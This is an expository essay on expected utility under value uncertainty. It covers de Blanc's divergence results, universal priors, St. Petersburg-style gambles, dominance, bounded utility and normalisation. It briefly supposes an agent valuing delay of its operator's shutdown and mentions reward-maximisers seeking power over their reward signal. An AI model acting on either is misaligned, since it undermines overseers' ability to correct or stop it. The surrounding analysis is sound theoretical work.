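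A computable utility function is continuous, meaning that sequences that agree for long enough have nearly equal utilities. The space of infinite sequences over a finite alphabet is compact, and every continuous real-valued function on a compact space is bounded. De Blanc notes that any computable utility function that is unbounded above is also computably unbounded above, but no such function exists when there are only finitely many perceptions.

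The theorem still applies to some discontinuous utility functions, such as a function U that counts the 0s before the first 1 and assigns zero to the sequence of all 0s. A sequence that matches the all-0s sequence for a million steps and then has a 1 has a utility of a million. A program that has read only 0s, however many, cannot put an upper bound on the utility, so U is not computable in de Blanc's sense even though it is computably unbounded. An agent could plausibly have such a utility function, for example if it valued the number of steps before its operator switched it off and assigned some finite value to never being switched off.

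AIXI, Hutter's theoretical model of an agent that maximises expected reward under a universal prior, is not affected in its standard form. Its rewards come from a finite set, and the discount factors applied to them have a finite sum, so the total reward is bounded. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extend AIXI to other utility functions over histories of actions and perceptions. They assume finite alphabets and require utility to be continuous, so these functions are bounded too.

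They require continuity because an optimal policy may not exist without it. They imagine an agent that receives a reward only the first time it takes a certain action, and the reward at step t is 1 − 1/t. Acting eventually is better than never acting, but whichever step the agent plans to act on, it would do better to wait one step longer. This utility function is discontinuous, but its values lie between 0 and 1, so every policy has a finite expected utility even though none is optimal.

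Discounting the future is not a general solution either. One commenter in the LessWrong thread suggested that the 2009 theorem could be read as an argument for time discounting. Discounting makes total utility bounded if the reward at each step is bounded. But if the reward for a single perception can be arbitrarily large, multiplying it by a fixed discount factor leaves it unbounded. The 2007 model has only one step, so discounting does not apply to it.

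Compactness does not guarantee that expected utility converges when an agent is unsure what it should value. If the agent has finite senses, each computable value hypothesis U = s·r over its perceptions is bounded, but the bound grows with s, and no single bound covers all the hypotheses. De Blanc's argument still applies if program n outputs a scale instead of an environment's response. Suppose the agent gives the hypothesis with that scale a credence of at least b(n), where b is computable and positive for every program that finishes. Then an action whose expected r is positive has infinitely many terms of at least 1 in its score. The divergence of s·m(s) under the universal prior is a special case. Replacing 2^(−length) with a steeper computable penalty would not change the result.

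### Utility equal to complexity

De Blanc remarks that an uncomputable utility function can be unbounded and still have finite expectations. In his example, the utility of a sequence of perceptions is its Kolmogorov complexity. Whether the example works depends on the agent's prior.

The expected complexity of an agent's perceptions is finite if the agent follows a computable policy and the prior gives program i a weight proportional to 2^(−i). Given i and the policy, we can reconstruct the agent's perceptions in the environment that program i computes. Describing i takes about log i + 2 log log i bits, and describing the policy takes a fixed number. So the complexity of the perceptions grows at most about as fast as log i, while the weights shrink like 2^(−i), and the sum that defines the expected complexity converges.

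It does not work for the universal prior m. Tadaki (2008), in *The Tsallis entropy and the Shannon entropy of a universal probability*, proves that the Shannon entropy of m is infinite. Entropy is the average of −log P(x), weighted by P(x), and −log m(x) equals the Kolmogorov complexity K(x) up to a constant, so the expected Kolmogorov complexity of a string drawn from m is also infinite.

A counting argument shows this. A string of n bits has complexity at most n + K(n) plus a constant, since a program can specify n and then list the bits. So each of the 2^n strings of that length has a weight of at least a constant times 2^(−n)·m(n). At least half of them have a complexity of n − 1 or more, because there are too few shorter programs to produce more than half. Together, the strings of length n therefore contribute at least a constant times (n − 1)·m(n) to the expected complexity. The sum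 over all n diverges because m gives whole numbers an infinite mean.

Under a prior that weights environments by their complexity, as Solomonoff's does, the expected complexity of the agent's perceptions is also infinite. For each string s, some environment presents s one symbol at a time, marks the end and then repeats a single symbol forever. This environment has probability at least a constant times m(s), and the sequence it produces is about as complex as s.

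The domination proof for m does not cover this case directly, because K can be approximated only from above. Tadaki instead uses the product K(s)·2^(−K(s)). As a program finds shorter descriptions of s, its estimate of K(s) falls and, except at very small values, its estimate of the product rises, so the product can be approximated from below. If the sum of these products over all s were finite, m would dominate them and K(s) would be bounded. Since K(s) is unbounded, the sum diverges. The proof also works for any computable function of K that tends to infinity without growing too quickly, so the sum would still diverge if utility were the logarithm of complexity.

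An agent with the universal prior needs a utility function that grows even more slowly, such as β, the function derived earlier from the Busy Beaver. The following table assumes that the output of the environment is a whole number, as in the 2007 model:

| Utility of the output | Prior with weights 2^(−i) | Universal prior |
|---|---|---|
| Any bounded function | finite | finite |
| Any unbounded computable function | infinite or undefined | infinite or undefined |
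| Kolmogorov complexity, K | finite | infinite |
| β | finite | finite |

### De Blanc's four ways out

De Blanc lists four responses, one of which is to use an uncomputable utility function. This makes expected utility finite in the cases marked in the table, but the agent could not calculate its own utilities and would have to care about very little besides program length.

Another response is to define utility on something other than perceptions. De Blanc calls his use of perceptions perhaps "the most philosophically questionable assumption" in the paper. He compares it to supposing that people care about their perceptions of their families and not about the families themselves. If utility depends directly on the world, his 2009 theorem no longer applies, and whether expectations exist depends on the utility function. He suspects that the argument could be extended to some of these cases,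 and Hänni's construction already gives a divergence in one of them. This response also gives up the protection of compactness. An agent with a finite camera can receive only a bounded number of different images at each step, but the number of lives beyond the camera has no such bound.

De Blanc also considers a smaller set of hypotheses, on the grounds that perhaps an agent should not take every computable environment seriously. For example, an agent that considered only f₁, f₂, f₃, … from the failed counterexample would have an expected utility below 3, despite its unbounded utility function. But it would have to give zero probability to hypotheses that its evidence had not ruled out. A participant in the LessWrong thread gave the example of a hypothesis on which the laws of physics hold at all times except October 21, 2011. Few people would object to excluding that hypothesis, but the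 agent could never learn that an excluded hypothesis was true, because no amount of evidence raises a probability of zero.

De Blanc says that perhaps the simplest response is to use a bounded utility function, which guarantees convergence. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a later forum post, mentions his work while arguing for bounded utility. It presents the main alternative as putting all of one's probability on finitely many outcomes, which it rejects as unreasonable. De Blanc's theorems do not force a choice between these two options, because an expectation can be finite even with infinitely many outcomes and no upper limit on utility, as the biased-coin game showed.

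## Choosing between actions when expectations diverge

De Blanc's four responses all change either the utility function or the set of hypotheses. An agent that keeps both needs another way to choose. If every action has an expected utility of plus infinity, expected utility maximisation permits all of them. Suppose one action gives a 99% chance of a St. Petersburg gamble, whose expected prize is infinite, and a 1% chance of a billion years of torture. A second action reverses these probabilities. If the torture is finitely bad, both actions have an expected utility of plus infinity and the agent may take either. If the expected utilities are undefined, there is no maximum to choose.

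### Sums that depend on their order

Some undefined expectations look well behaved at first. In the Pasadena game, which Harris Nover and Alan Hájek introduced in 2004, a player flips a fair coin until the first heads. If that comes on flip n, the player wins 2^n/n when n is odd and pays 2^n/n when n is even. The contributions to the expectation are

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

which adds up to ln 2, or about 0.69. But the gains alone add up to infinity, and so do the losses. A series like this is conditionally convergent: it has a finite sum in one order, and other orders give other sums. Taking two gains for every loss gives 1.04, and taking one gain for every two losses gives 0.35. Bernhard Riemann proved that some order gives any total one likes.

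The first order looks natural for a coin because the flips come in sequence, but value hypotheses have no such sequence. An agent could list them by credence, by program length or by the kind of theory they belong to, and expected utility theory gives no reason to prefer any of these lists.

### Where a finite calculation stops

A real system sums over finitely many hypotheses, so it always gets a finite expected utility for each action. Suppose hypothesis n has credence 2^(−n) and multiplies the reward r by a scale of 3^n. Action a has r = 1 under odd-numbered hypotheses and r = −1 under even-numbered ones, while doing nothing always has r = 0. Hypothesis n then adds (3/2)^n to the expected utility of a if n is odd and subtracts it if n is even. Because these terms grow with n, whether a looks better than doing nothing depends on whether the last hypothesis included is odd or even.

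| Hypotheses included | Credence left out | V(a) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1.5 | a |
| 2 | 1/4 | −0.75 | nothing |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | −34 | nothing |
| 11 | 1 in 2,048 | 52 | a |
| 20 | 1 in 1.0 million | −1,995 | nothing |
| 21 | 1 in 2.1 million | 2,993 | a |

The last hypothesis the agent considers always outweighs the net total of the ones before it, so it alone determines the choice. Extra computing power does not help, because the sums do not converge. Two copies of the agent that differ only in how many hypotheses they can process may make opposite choices, with neither closer to a right answer.

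The choice can keep flipping even if the hypotheses don't alternate so neatly and most of them barely change the total. The agent only has to occasionally add a hypothesis that outweighs all the earlier ones combined and favours the other action. Under a complexity-weighted prior, this can happen whenever the agent reaches a short program for a much larger number. If all the large hypotheses favour the same action, the total still grows without limit, but the choice settles.

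### Comparing two actions state by state

An agent comparing actions a and b can avoid some infinities by subtracting the utility of b from the utility of a in each state before averaging. A state specifies both the facts and the correct value hypothesis. The average of these differences, weighted by probability, is called the relative expectation, and the agent prefers a if it is positive.

Relative expectation ranks the St. Petersburg gamble above a version that pays 1 less on the same flips, because the difference in payoff is always 1. It also ranks playing the gamble for certain above a 50% chance of playing it.

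This suits uncertainty about values well, because a hypothesis drops out whenever two actions do equally well under it, whatever its scale.

Russell describes a game, M, for which the method fails. The player flips a bonus coin along with the usual ones. If the bonus coin lands heads, M pays 1. If it lands tails, M pays 2W − 1, where W is what the St. Petersburg gamble pays on the other flips. M therefore pays 1 with probability 1/2, 3 with probability 1/4, 7 with probability 1/8 and so on, the same distribution as W − 1. But W − M equals W − 1 when the bonus coin lands heads and 1 − W when it lands tails. The positive and negative parts of its expectation both diverge, so the relative expectation is undefined.

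Under a complexity-weighted prior that includes both s·r and −s·r for every computable r, the relative expectation of two actions is also undefined if they differ in the expected value of even one such r.

### Raising a cap

Another method caps utilities and then raises the cap. The agent treats any utility above T as T and any below −T as −T, and prefers a to b if a has the higher capped expectation for every T beyond some point. The comparison depends only on the probability of each utility, so the agent prefers W to M as well as to W − 1. The capped expectation of the Pasadena game approaches ln 2, so the agent ranks the game above a guaranteed 0.5 and below a guaranteed 1.

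Deleting large utilities instead of capping them can rank even these games wrongly. If T is 2^n − 1, the agent counts the prize of 2^n − 1 in the worse game but not the corresponding prize of 2^n in W. The worse game then scores 2^(−n) higher, however large n is.

Capping does not settle the example in the table. At a cap of 3^N, V(a) is about 0.6 − 0.27·(−1.5)^N, so it still alternates between positive and negative as N increases, though with smaller swings than without the cap. The result can also depend on the shape of the cap. A St. Petersburg gamble with a random sign has a capped expectation of 0 if gains and losses have the same cap, but 1/2 if the cap on gains is twice the cap on losses. A cap in one hypothesis's units is also not a cap in another's, so an agent still has to decide which hypothesis's units to use.

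### Stochastic dominance

One action stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of utility and more likely to reach at least one level. This comparison does not use expectations. W dominates both W − 1 and M, however the coins are arranged.

Russell derives the rule from two simpler ideas: two prospects are equally good if each outcome is as likely under one as under the other, and one prospect is better than another if it is certain to turn out better. Anyone who rejects the first idea in this case would have to hold that it matters morally which coins determine the prize.

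But dominance leaves most choices open. For example, it does not rank a certain gain of 1 against a 20% chance of gaining 10, because the first is more likely to yield at least 1 and the second is more likely to yield at least 10. Christian Tarsney, whose theorem Russell uses, showed that dominance ranks many more options once the agent accounts for uncertainty about value that its choice does not affect.

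For example, suppose this background value has a Cauchy distribution centred on zero, with half its probability between −100 and 100. If the agent takes the certain 1, the total exceeds zero with probability 50.32%. The gamble raises this to 50.63% and is also more likely to exceed any other given total, so it now dominates. This result depends on the background's heavy tails. If the background were normal with standard deviation 100, the certain gain would be less likely to leave a total more than about 18 standard deviations below zero, so neither option would dominate.

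The background in this example is too narrow to force the agent to take long shots. A one-in-a-billion chance of 10^10 has ten times the expected value of a certain 1, but neither option dominates the other. If the background were spread over trillions instead of hundreds, the long shot would dominate. How fanatical the rule is therefore depends on how uncertain the agent is about everything it cannot affect.

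Dominance also conflicts with separability, an assumption that makes relative expectation attractive. Under separability, adding the same background to two options never changes their ranking. Russell shows the conflict by adapting a proof by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane. Let M′, the mirror image of M, pay 2W − 1 if the bonus coin lands heads and 1 if tails. W dominates both M and M′. By separability, two copies of W are better than M plus W, which is better than M plus M′. But M and M′ together pay exactly 2W in every state, so two copies of W would have to be better than themselves.

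### Ignoring small probabilities

An agent can also treat every probability below some threshold as zero. With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, it ignores the one-in-a-million hypothesis B from the earlier examples at any scale, and follows A. It values the St. Petersburg gamble at 16, because each prize that takes more than 16 flips has a probability below the threshold.

The result depends on how the agent divides the possibilities. If it splits a hypothesis with 1% credence into 10,000 equally likely variants, each has one chance in a million and the agent ignores them all. The rule also cannot rank two actions that differ only in cases below the threshold. Suppose a precaution prevents a fatal accident that would otherwise happen on one drive in 10 million. The agent sees no reason to take the precaution on any particular drive, even though the chance of an accident over 50,000 drives without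 it is 0.5%.

Ignoring the best and worst tails of each action's overall distribution makes the choice independent of how possibilities are divided, but it still depends on how much of the tails is ignored. If the scale follows a Pareto distribution with α = 1/2, discarding the largest scales up to a total probability of ε leaves an expected scale of 1/ε − 1. Making ε ten times smaller therefore makes the hypothesis about ten times as important.

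Beckstead and Thomas call a willingness to pursue tiny chances of enormous gains "recklessness", but they also examine the drawbacks of refusing such chances. Suppose an agent can create a thousand happy lives for certain, or exchange this for a 99% chance of creating ten times as many. It can then reduce that chance by another 1% for ten times as many again, and so on. Each exchange looks worth making. After 2,000 of them, the agent has about a two-in-a-billion chance of creating 10^2003 lives. If its preferences are transitive, it prefers that to the original thousand.

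Suppose an agent can repeatedly trade a prize for a much larger one that is slightly less likely. If it refuses to end up with a tiny chance of an enormous prize, it must refuse at least one of these trades, however much larger the new prize is. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity. An agent that ignores probabilities below a threshold is timid at that threshold, where a tiny drop in probability makes it treat any prize as worthless.

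Russell restates their argument that timidity makes choices depend on unrelated events far away. Suppose action a has a 98% chance of creating a million lives, and action b creates a thousand lives in a different 1% of cases. Clearly a is better. Now suppose a distant galaxy contains another thousand people in exactly the cases where a would succeed. Counting everyone, a gives a 98% chance of 1,001,000 lives and b gives a 99% chance of 1,000. An agent that is timid at these numbers would choose b because of a galaxy it can't affect.

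This argument relies on separability, which Russell proves is incompatible with stochastic dominance if only the number of lives matters. A version restricted to prospects with finitely many outcomes is compatible with dominance and is enough for the argument. But Russell doubts that there is a reason to accept the restricted version that isn't also a reason to accept the general one.

He makes a similar reply to Wilkinson, who uses Tarsney's theorem to argue for fanaticism. Without fanaticism, an agent uncertain about the background may prefer a long shot, yet know that it would stop preferring it whatever the background turned out to be. Wilkinson finds this absurd, but a fanatical agent has the same problem. Given two independent St. Petersburg gambles, one with slightly better prizes, the agent prefers the better one. Once it learns what that gamble paid, it will prefer the other, because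 any actual prize is finite and the other gamble's expected value is infinite.

### A lottery worse than itself

These difficulties do not come only from badly chosen rules. Call any probability distribution over outcomes a lottery, and write A < B if the agent prefers lottery B to lottery A. No preference relation has all three of these properties:

1. Antisymmetry: the agent never has both A < B and B < A.
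2. Unbounded utilities: there are outcomes X0, X1, X2, X4, X8, … with X0 < ½X0 + ½X1, X1 < ½X0 + ½X2, X2 < ½X0 + ½X4, and so on. Measured from X0, each outcome from X2 onwards is more than twice as good as the one before.
3. Dominance: if the agent prefers each of B1, B2, B3, … to the corresponding A1, A2, A3, …, it also prefers a mixture of the B's to a mixture of the A's with the same probabilities. This holds for infinitely many lotteries as well as for finitely many.

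To prove this, consider the lottery

L = ½X0 + ¼X1 + ⅛X2 + (1/16)X4 + …

By the second property, the agent would prefer to replace each outcome with a half chance of the next one and a half chance of X0. Making all the replacements gives

½(½X0 + ½X1) + ¼(½X0 + ½X2) + ⅛(½X0 + ½X4) + …

By dominance, the new lottery is better than L. But it gives X0 with probability ¼ + ⅛ + 1/16 + … = ½, X1 with probability ¼, X2 with probability ⅛, and so on. This is the same lottery as L, so L < L, which violates antisymmetry.

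The only sums in the proof are sums of probabilities, which come to 1 in any order, so the proof does not illegitimately reorder a divergent series. It also does not assume that the agent has a utility function, can compare every pair of lotteries or has transitive preferences.

Each substitute rule avoids the contradiction by giving up one of the properties. Stochastic dominance gives up the second, because it does not rank a certain X1 against a half chance of X2. The rule with a rising cap gives up the third. Suppose X0 has utility 0 and the other outcomes have utilities 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on. Replacing a certain 9 with a half chance of 27 counts as a gain only once the cap is above 18. At any cap, infinitely many of these replacements still count as losses, and they cancel the benefit of those that count as gains.

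### Stronger versions

The contradiction is harder to avoid if outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good. Action a in the table is an example. If the agent groups its hypotheses in pairs, starting with the first, each pair contributes a negative amount: 1.5 − 2.25, then 3.4 − 5.1, and so on. If it leaves the first hypothesis on its own and pairs the rest, the first contributes 1.5 and every pair also contributes a positive amount. So a is both a mixture of lotteries that are all worse than doing nothing and a mixture of lotteries that are all better.

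The contradiction therefore follows from a much weaker dominance principle: a mixture of lotteries that are all better than some fixed outcome is better than that outcome, and likewise for worse. The agent also cannot avoid the contradiction by calling the lotteries equal. Suppose that for any gain there is a loss large enough for a ⅓ risk of it to offset a ⅔ chance of the gain, and similarly for any loss. Suppose also that a mixture of lotteries that are all at least as good as an outcome is at least as good as that outcome, and likewise for "no better than". Regrouping then gives a lottery that is no better than X0 but at least as good as X1. Since X1 is better than X0, this violates transitivity.

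If there are only arbitrarily good outcomes, an agent can satisfy the weak principles by treating all infinitely good lotteries as equal. It would then be indifferent between a St. Petersburg gamble and a half chance of one. Another theorem rules this out by requiring that a mixture of a better and a worse lottery lie strictly between them. It also assumes transitivity and a dominance principle for "at least as good as". The proof uses a lottery with a heavier tail:

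L = (1/3)X0 + (2/9)X1 + (4/27)X2 + (8/81)X4 + …

Replace X1 with X0, which makes the lottery no better. Then match each remaining good outcome with an equal probability of X0, and replace the two with the next outcome down, which is worse than an even chance of either. The result is

L′ = (1/9)X0 + (8/27)X1 + (16/81)X2 + …

so L is at least as good as L′. But L is also exactly ¼X0 + ¾L′. Since L′ is better than X0, which takes a few more lines to prove, diluting it with X0 must make it worse. L is therefore both at least as good as L′ and worse than it.

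### Which assumption to give up

An agent can have an unbounded utility function without facing these lotteries if it considers only lotteries under which that function is integrable. Mixing finitely many of them gives another integrable lottery, since the mixture's expected absolute utility is a weighted average of finite numbers. Learning that an event with probability p has occurred multiplies the expected absolute utility by at most 1/p, so it stays finite. Neither mixing nor learning can therefore produce L from integrable lotteries. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's standard derivation of expected utility needs only finite mixtures, so it doesn't require the agent to rank infinite ones.

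An agent can consistently limit its preferences to a permitted set of probability distributions, because the theorems assume preferences over every distribution. Whether the agent's actual beliefs belong to that set is a harder question. If its utility is proportional to the number of happy people, it must be confident enough that the universe is not enormous. The hypothesis that someone runs a St. Petersburg gamble for n rounds takes few bits to describe, so its probability has to fall much faster than its complexity rises. A leverage penalty would have this effect, but the universal prior does not, since no unbounded computable utility function is integrable under it.

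A stricter proposal allows only lotteries with finitely many outcomes. In its support, people can consider only finitely many possibilities at once, and an infinite set of outcomes can exist even if no single belief covers all of it. But an agent may face infinitely many possible decisions, each with finitely many outcomes. Its parents' decision about how to raise it could affect all of those decisions, and so have infinitely many possible outcomes. Also, an agent that can always think of one more possible universe has an unending series of finite lotteries instead of a single one. The probabilities in that series may converge while the expected utilities swing more and more widely, as they do in the table.

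Others would keep the infinite lotteries and restrict dominance. A St. Petersburg gamble is better than each of its own prizes, so applying dominance to those prizes makes the gamble better than itself. On this view, dominance was designed for well-behaved cases and should not apply to gambles that are better than all their possible prizes.

That restriction creates a practical problem. Suppose the agent holds a St. Petersburg ticket, is about to learn its prize, and can then exchange that prize for a new ticket at a fee of 100. The agent will make the exchange whatever the prize is. It can foresee this, so learning the prize amounts to exchanging its ticket for an equally good one minus 100, and it would rather pay 50 not to find out. Nobody could exploit the agent in exactly this way, because nobody can sell a real ticket with unlimited prizes. But the problem with dominance also arises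 in ordinary estimates of how much good an action will do, if the agent's uncertainty about the size of the future has a heavy enough tail.

A more drastic response is to stop ranking lotteries. The agent would compare uncertain situations directly, perhaps using information that a probability distribution leaves out, such as the order in which it thought of the possibilities. It would then need a reason to prefer one order to another, and value hypotheses, unlike the coin flips in the Pasadena game, have no natural order.

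## Bounding utility and normalising value hypotheses

An agent can keep its prior and still get usable expectations by changing the utility functions it averages. It can set upper and lower bounds on utility, or rescale every value hypothesis by a fixed rule before adding them up.

### A common bound

If every hypothesis assigns every outcome a utility between −M and M, then the expected utility of every action also lies between −M and M under any prior, including a Pareto prior with α = 1/2 and the universal prior.

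All the hypotheses must share the same bound. If each has its own bound and these bounds grow without limit, the credence-weighted sum can still diverge, as it did with credences 2^(−i) and scales 2^i. Taking logarithms failed because it only slows the growth of utility, which is not enough under the universal prior.

A common bound also limits the effect of mistakes in the prior. If an agent moves a fraction ε of its credence from some hypotheses to others, no action's score changes by more than 2Mε. A one-in-a-billion credence in the universal prior, which made the expectation undefined without a bound, changes a score by at most 0.000002 when M = 1,000.

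### How AIXI gets its bound

AIXI avoids de Blanc's divergence because its total discounted reward is bounded. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, assumes each reward lies between 0 and 1. With discount factors 1, 0.99, 0.99² and so on, the total can't exceed 100. Leike divides this total by the sum of the factors, so the value of every policy also lies between 0 and 1.

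These assumptions also make finite calculations reliable. If the agent ignores everything after a certain step, its error is at most the share of the total discount weight that falls after that step. With a discount factor of 0.99, planning 459 steps ahead gives a policy's value to within 0.01. By contrast, in the earlier example with scales of 3^n, adding one more hypothesis could always reverse the choice.

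AIXI avoids the problem of scale partly because it is certain about what to value. Its hypotheses differ on which actions bring reward, but a reward of 1 counts the same under all of them. An agent that is unsure what reward should measure needs a more general framework.

### Wyeth and Hutter's utility functions

Wyeth and Hutter replace AIXI's sum of rewards with a utility function u over histories (sequences of actions and perceptions). They want to let designers specify the agent's goals directly, because an agent that maximises a reward signal may seek power to control that signal.

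The main technical difficulty is that some hypotheses in the universal prior stop making predictions. A program may output a few perceptions and then run forever without producing another. The probabilities it gives to the possible next perceptions then add up to less than the probability of the history so far. The difference is called the semimeasure loss.

One interpretation is that the loss is the probability that the agent dies at that point. The designer then assigns utilities to finite histories as well as infinite ones, and the agent calculates an ordinary expectation. Wyeth and Hutter also consider treating the loss as ignorance about what happens next. In that case the agent uses a Choquet integral, which extends expectation to non-additive weights.

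For a non-negative utility function, the Choquet integral is the area under the curve that shows, for each level b, how much weight the hypothesis definitely places on utilities of at least b. Suppose a hypothesis gives weight 0.5 to a history with utility 3 and 0.3 to one with utility 1, leaving 0.2 unassigned, and the worst possible utility is 0. The curve has height 0.8 between 0 and 1 and height 0.5 between 1 and 3, so the area is 0.8 + 1.0 = 1.8. Assigning the missing 0.2 to the worst history gives the same expected utility. For bounded utilities, the Choquet integral equals the lowest expectation among the probability distributions that fill in the missing weight.

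The interpretation can change what the agent does. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, the agent repeatedly chooses 1 or 2 and receives that number as its reward, but each choice of 2 has a 50% chance of ending the interaction. Successive rewards have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always choosing 1 has value 1. If ending the interaction means death with no further reward, always choosing 2 has value 2/3, so the agent should always choose 1. The Choquet integral gives always choosing 2 a value of 4/3, because even the worst continuation has a reward of 1 at every step, and this favours choosing 2 instead.

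If we subtract 1 from both rewards, always choosing the safe action is worth 0 and always choosing the risky one is worth 1/3, on either interpretation. So adding a constant to every reward can reverse the decision if the loss means death, but not if the agent uses the Choquet integral. Leike's statement that rewards can be rescaled freely therefore applies only to environments whose probabilities add up to 1.

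Wyeth and Hutter require u to be continuous so that an optimal policy exists. Because the space of histories is compact, continuity also implies that u is bounded, though they don't list boundedness as an assumption.

Compactness also means that for any margin of error, a single number of steps is enough to determine every history's utility to within that margin. So an agent of this kind cannot value each additional step of survival equally. It could assign utility 1 − 2^(−n) to surviving n steps and 1 to surviving forever, but then it would care very little about anything after the first few dozen steps.

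This framework can include uncertainty about values. Suppose every hypothesis has a continuous utility function and all the functions share a bound M. Leaving out hypotheses with a total credence of ε changes the credence-weighted sum by at most Mε on every history, so the finite sums converge uniformly and the full sum is continuous. The agent can then use this sum as its single utility function u. The Choquet integral also requires a lower bound on utility. Without one, the integral's negative part would be infinite if a hypothesis left some weight unassigned from the start.

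### How large the bound can be

An agent can still be fanatical when its expected utilities are finite. Suppose hypothesis B from the earlier example, which has a probability of one in a million, assigns action b the maximum utility M. Then b has an expected utility of M/1,000,000, while action a has about 1, so the agent chooses b once M exceeds about a million. At M = 10^9, the expected utility of b is about a thousand times that of a.

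If utilities lie between −M and M, hypotheses with a total credence of ε can shift the difference in expected utility between two actions by at most 2Mε. M therefore has to be small compared with 1/ε to keep these hypotheses from dominating the comparison. If the other hypotheses favour one action by 1 unit of expected utility, hypotheses with a total credence of one in a million cannot overturn that preference as long as M is below 500,000.

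But if saving one life counts as 1, an agent with a bound as low as M = 500,000 cannot treat the loss of a billion lives as more than 500,000 times as bad as the loss of one. This makes it timid about large stakes, in the sense discussed earlier. Raising M to ten billion would let the agent distinguish between disasters on the scale of the world's population, but a hypothesis with a credence of one in ten billion could then count as much as the loss of a single life.

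The effect of a bound also depends on where the count starts. Suppose the utility of n lives is M·(1 − e^(−n/M)), which rises towards M and is almost linear for small n. If n counts everyone alive, then with a population of eight billion and M = 500,000, saving one more life adds only about e^(−16,000) to utility, so the agent would have almost no incentive to save anyone. To avoid this, the designer could let n count only the lives that depend on the agent's choice, but the agent would then need a rule for separating its own effects from everything else.

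Like the rising cap discussed earlier, a common bound also needs a common unit, and it doesn't supply one.

### Does rationality require bounded utility?

Decision theory offers a principled argument for bounding utility. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory begins with preferences between acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. If an agent's preferences satisfy seven axioms, it behaves as though it assigned probabilities to the states and utilities to the outcomes, and chose the act with the highest expected utility. Fishburn's *Utility Theory for Decision Making* (1970) showed that the axioms also imply that the utilities are bounded. Later statements of the theorem, such as the one in *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2015), include boundedness.

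The bound on utility comes mostly from the seventh axiom. *Quantum Probability and Decision Theory, Revisited* paraphrases it as requiring that an agent who prefers one act to every consequence of a second act also prefer the first act to the second. The paper counts this among the axioms of pure rationality, unlike the sixth, which requires that the agent can divide the possible states very finely.

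Two versions of the St. Petersburg gamble show how the axioms conflict with unbounded utility. Let W be the usual version, with its prizes in units of utility. Let W* be the same gamble, except that it pays 1 instead of 2 if the first flip is heads. The agent must prefer W, because the gambles differ only in that case, where W pays more. But W* is also better than any fixed prize, because stopping it after enough flips would already give a higher expected utility than that prize. W* is therefore better than every prize W could pay, so by the seventh axiom the agent must prefer W* to W, which is a contradiction. If utilities are bounded, nobody can construct W.

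The argument also depends on which acts the agent has to rank. *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles* (2023) explains that Savage's theory requires bounded utility because the states can be split into infinitely many events of non-zero probability and every assignment of outcomes to states counts as an act. W is therefore an act even if no one could ever offer it. The paper uses a smaller set of acts and proves from its axioms that expected utility is finite, without requiring utility to be bounded.

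Other theories give up different parts of Savage's. *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics"* (1993) uses a condition called truncation-continuity, which says roughly that a preference for one act over another still holds if we cap the better act's outcomes at a high enough level. Utility can then be unbounded, as long as the acts have finite expectations. *An Axiomatic Model of Unbounded Utility Functions* drops the requirement that the agent can compare every pair of acts. A forum post, *Utility need not be bounded*, compares gambles like W to functions that have no integral. It argues that there is no reason to require every gamble to have a value, just as mathematicians do not require every function to have an integral.

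Savage's axioms therefore give a strong reason to bound utility only if a rational agent must rank every conceivable gamble. That requirement is hard to avoid for an agent that uses the universal prior, because its own beliefs already include gambles like W. It must then either bound its utilities or change its beliefs. The axioms don't determine how large the bound should be, so they don't prevent fanaticism.

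### Valuing more life without limit

Baker objects that an agent unsure of its values cannot simply decide that they are bounded. Total welfarism, one of the moral theories it might consider, holds that each additional happy life makes the world better by the same amount. A theory on which the value of extra lives levels off would be a rival to total welfarism, and an agent with some credence in total welfarism would still have to take it into account.

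He cites Bradley Monton's argument that one can always imagine more orphans who would benefit from a decision, and that their well-being matters just as much as that of those already counted. Under the formula above, the millionth orphan matters only about 14% as much as the first when M = 500,000.

Baker then considers an attempt to connect this dispute to Savage's. Perhaps a moral theory tells an agent which utility function to adopt, and rational agents can only adopt bounded ones. If so, no serious moral theory is unbounded. Baker replies that it seems perfectly rational to value each additional happy day of life equally and to be risk-neutral in pursuing them. An agent with these preferences has unbounded utility. He does not claim that this settles the matter, but an agent with any doubt that rationality requires bounded utility has some credence in an unbounded theory, which is enough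 to bring back the problem.

This reply is persuasive about ordinary choices, such as one between ten happy days and a half chance of thirty, but weaker for gambles with infinitely many outcomes. Someone who values days equally and accepts all of Savage's axioms contradicts themselves when comparing W with W*, so the intuition about happy days is also a reason to reject one of the axioms or limit the gambles to which the axioms apply. A designer can also impose a bound without claiming it is morally correct. The agent would then knowingly act on a distorted version of total welfarism, but the distortion would be small as long as the stakes stayed far below M.

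### Range and variance normalisation

Normalisation provides the missing common unit by rescaling each value hypothesis so that some statistical property, such as the spread of its utilities, is the same for all of them. After rescaling, U = s·r and U = r are the same function, so the prior on s no longer has an effect.

Range normalisation divides each utility function by the difference between its highest and lowest values. Variance normalisation divides it by its standard deviation, so that every hypothesis has a variance of 1. The standard deviation depends on the weight given to each outcome. In the following example, the four outcomes have equal weight and the agent can choose any of them with certainty.

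| Hypothesis | Credence | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Outcome 4 | Range | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded | 0.55 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1.12 |
| Absolutist | 0.449999 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Extreme | 0.000001 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10^9 | 10^9 | 4.3 × 10^8 |

The credence-weighted scores depend on the method:

| Method | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Outcome 4 | Choice |
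|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No normalisation | 1.65 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1,000.45 | 4 |
| Range | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 3 |
| Variance | 1.48 | 0.98 | 1.39 | 0.90 | 1 |

Without normalisation, the Extreme hypothesis determines the choice. Range and variance normalisation both remove its influence, and multiplying its utilities by another trillion would not restore it. The two methods weight the other two hypotheses differently. The Absolutist hypothesis puts every outcome at the top or bottom of its scale, so its standard deviation is large for its range. Variance normalisation therefore gives it less influence relative to the Graded hypothesis than range normalisation does.

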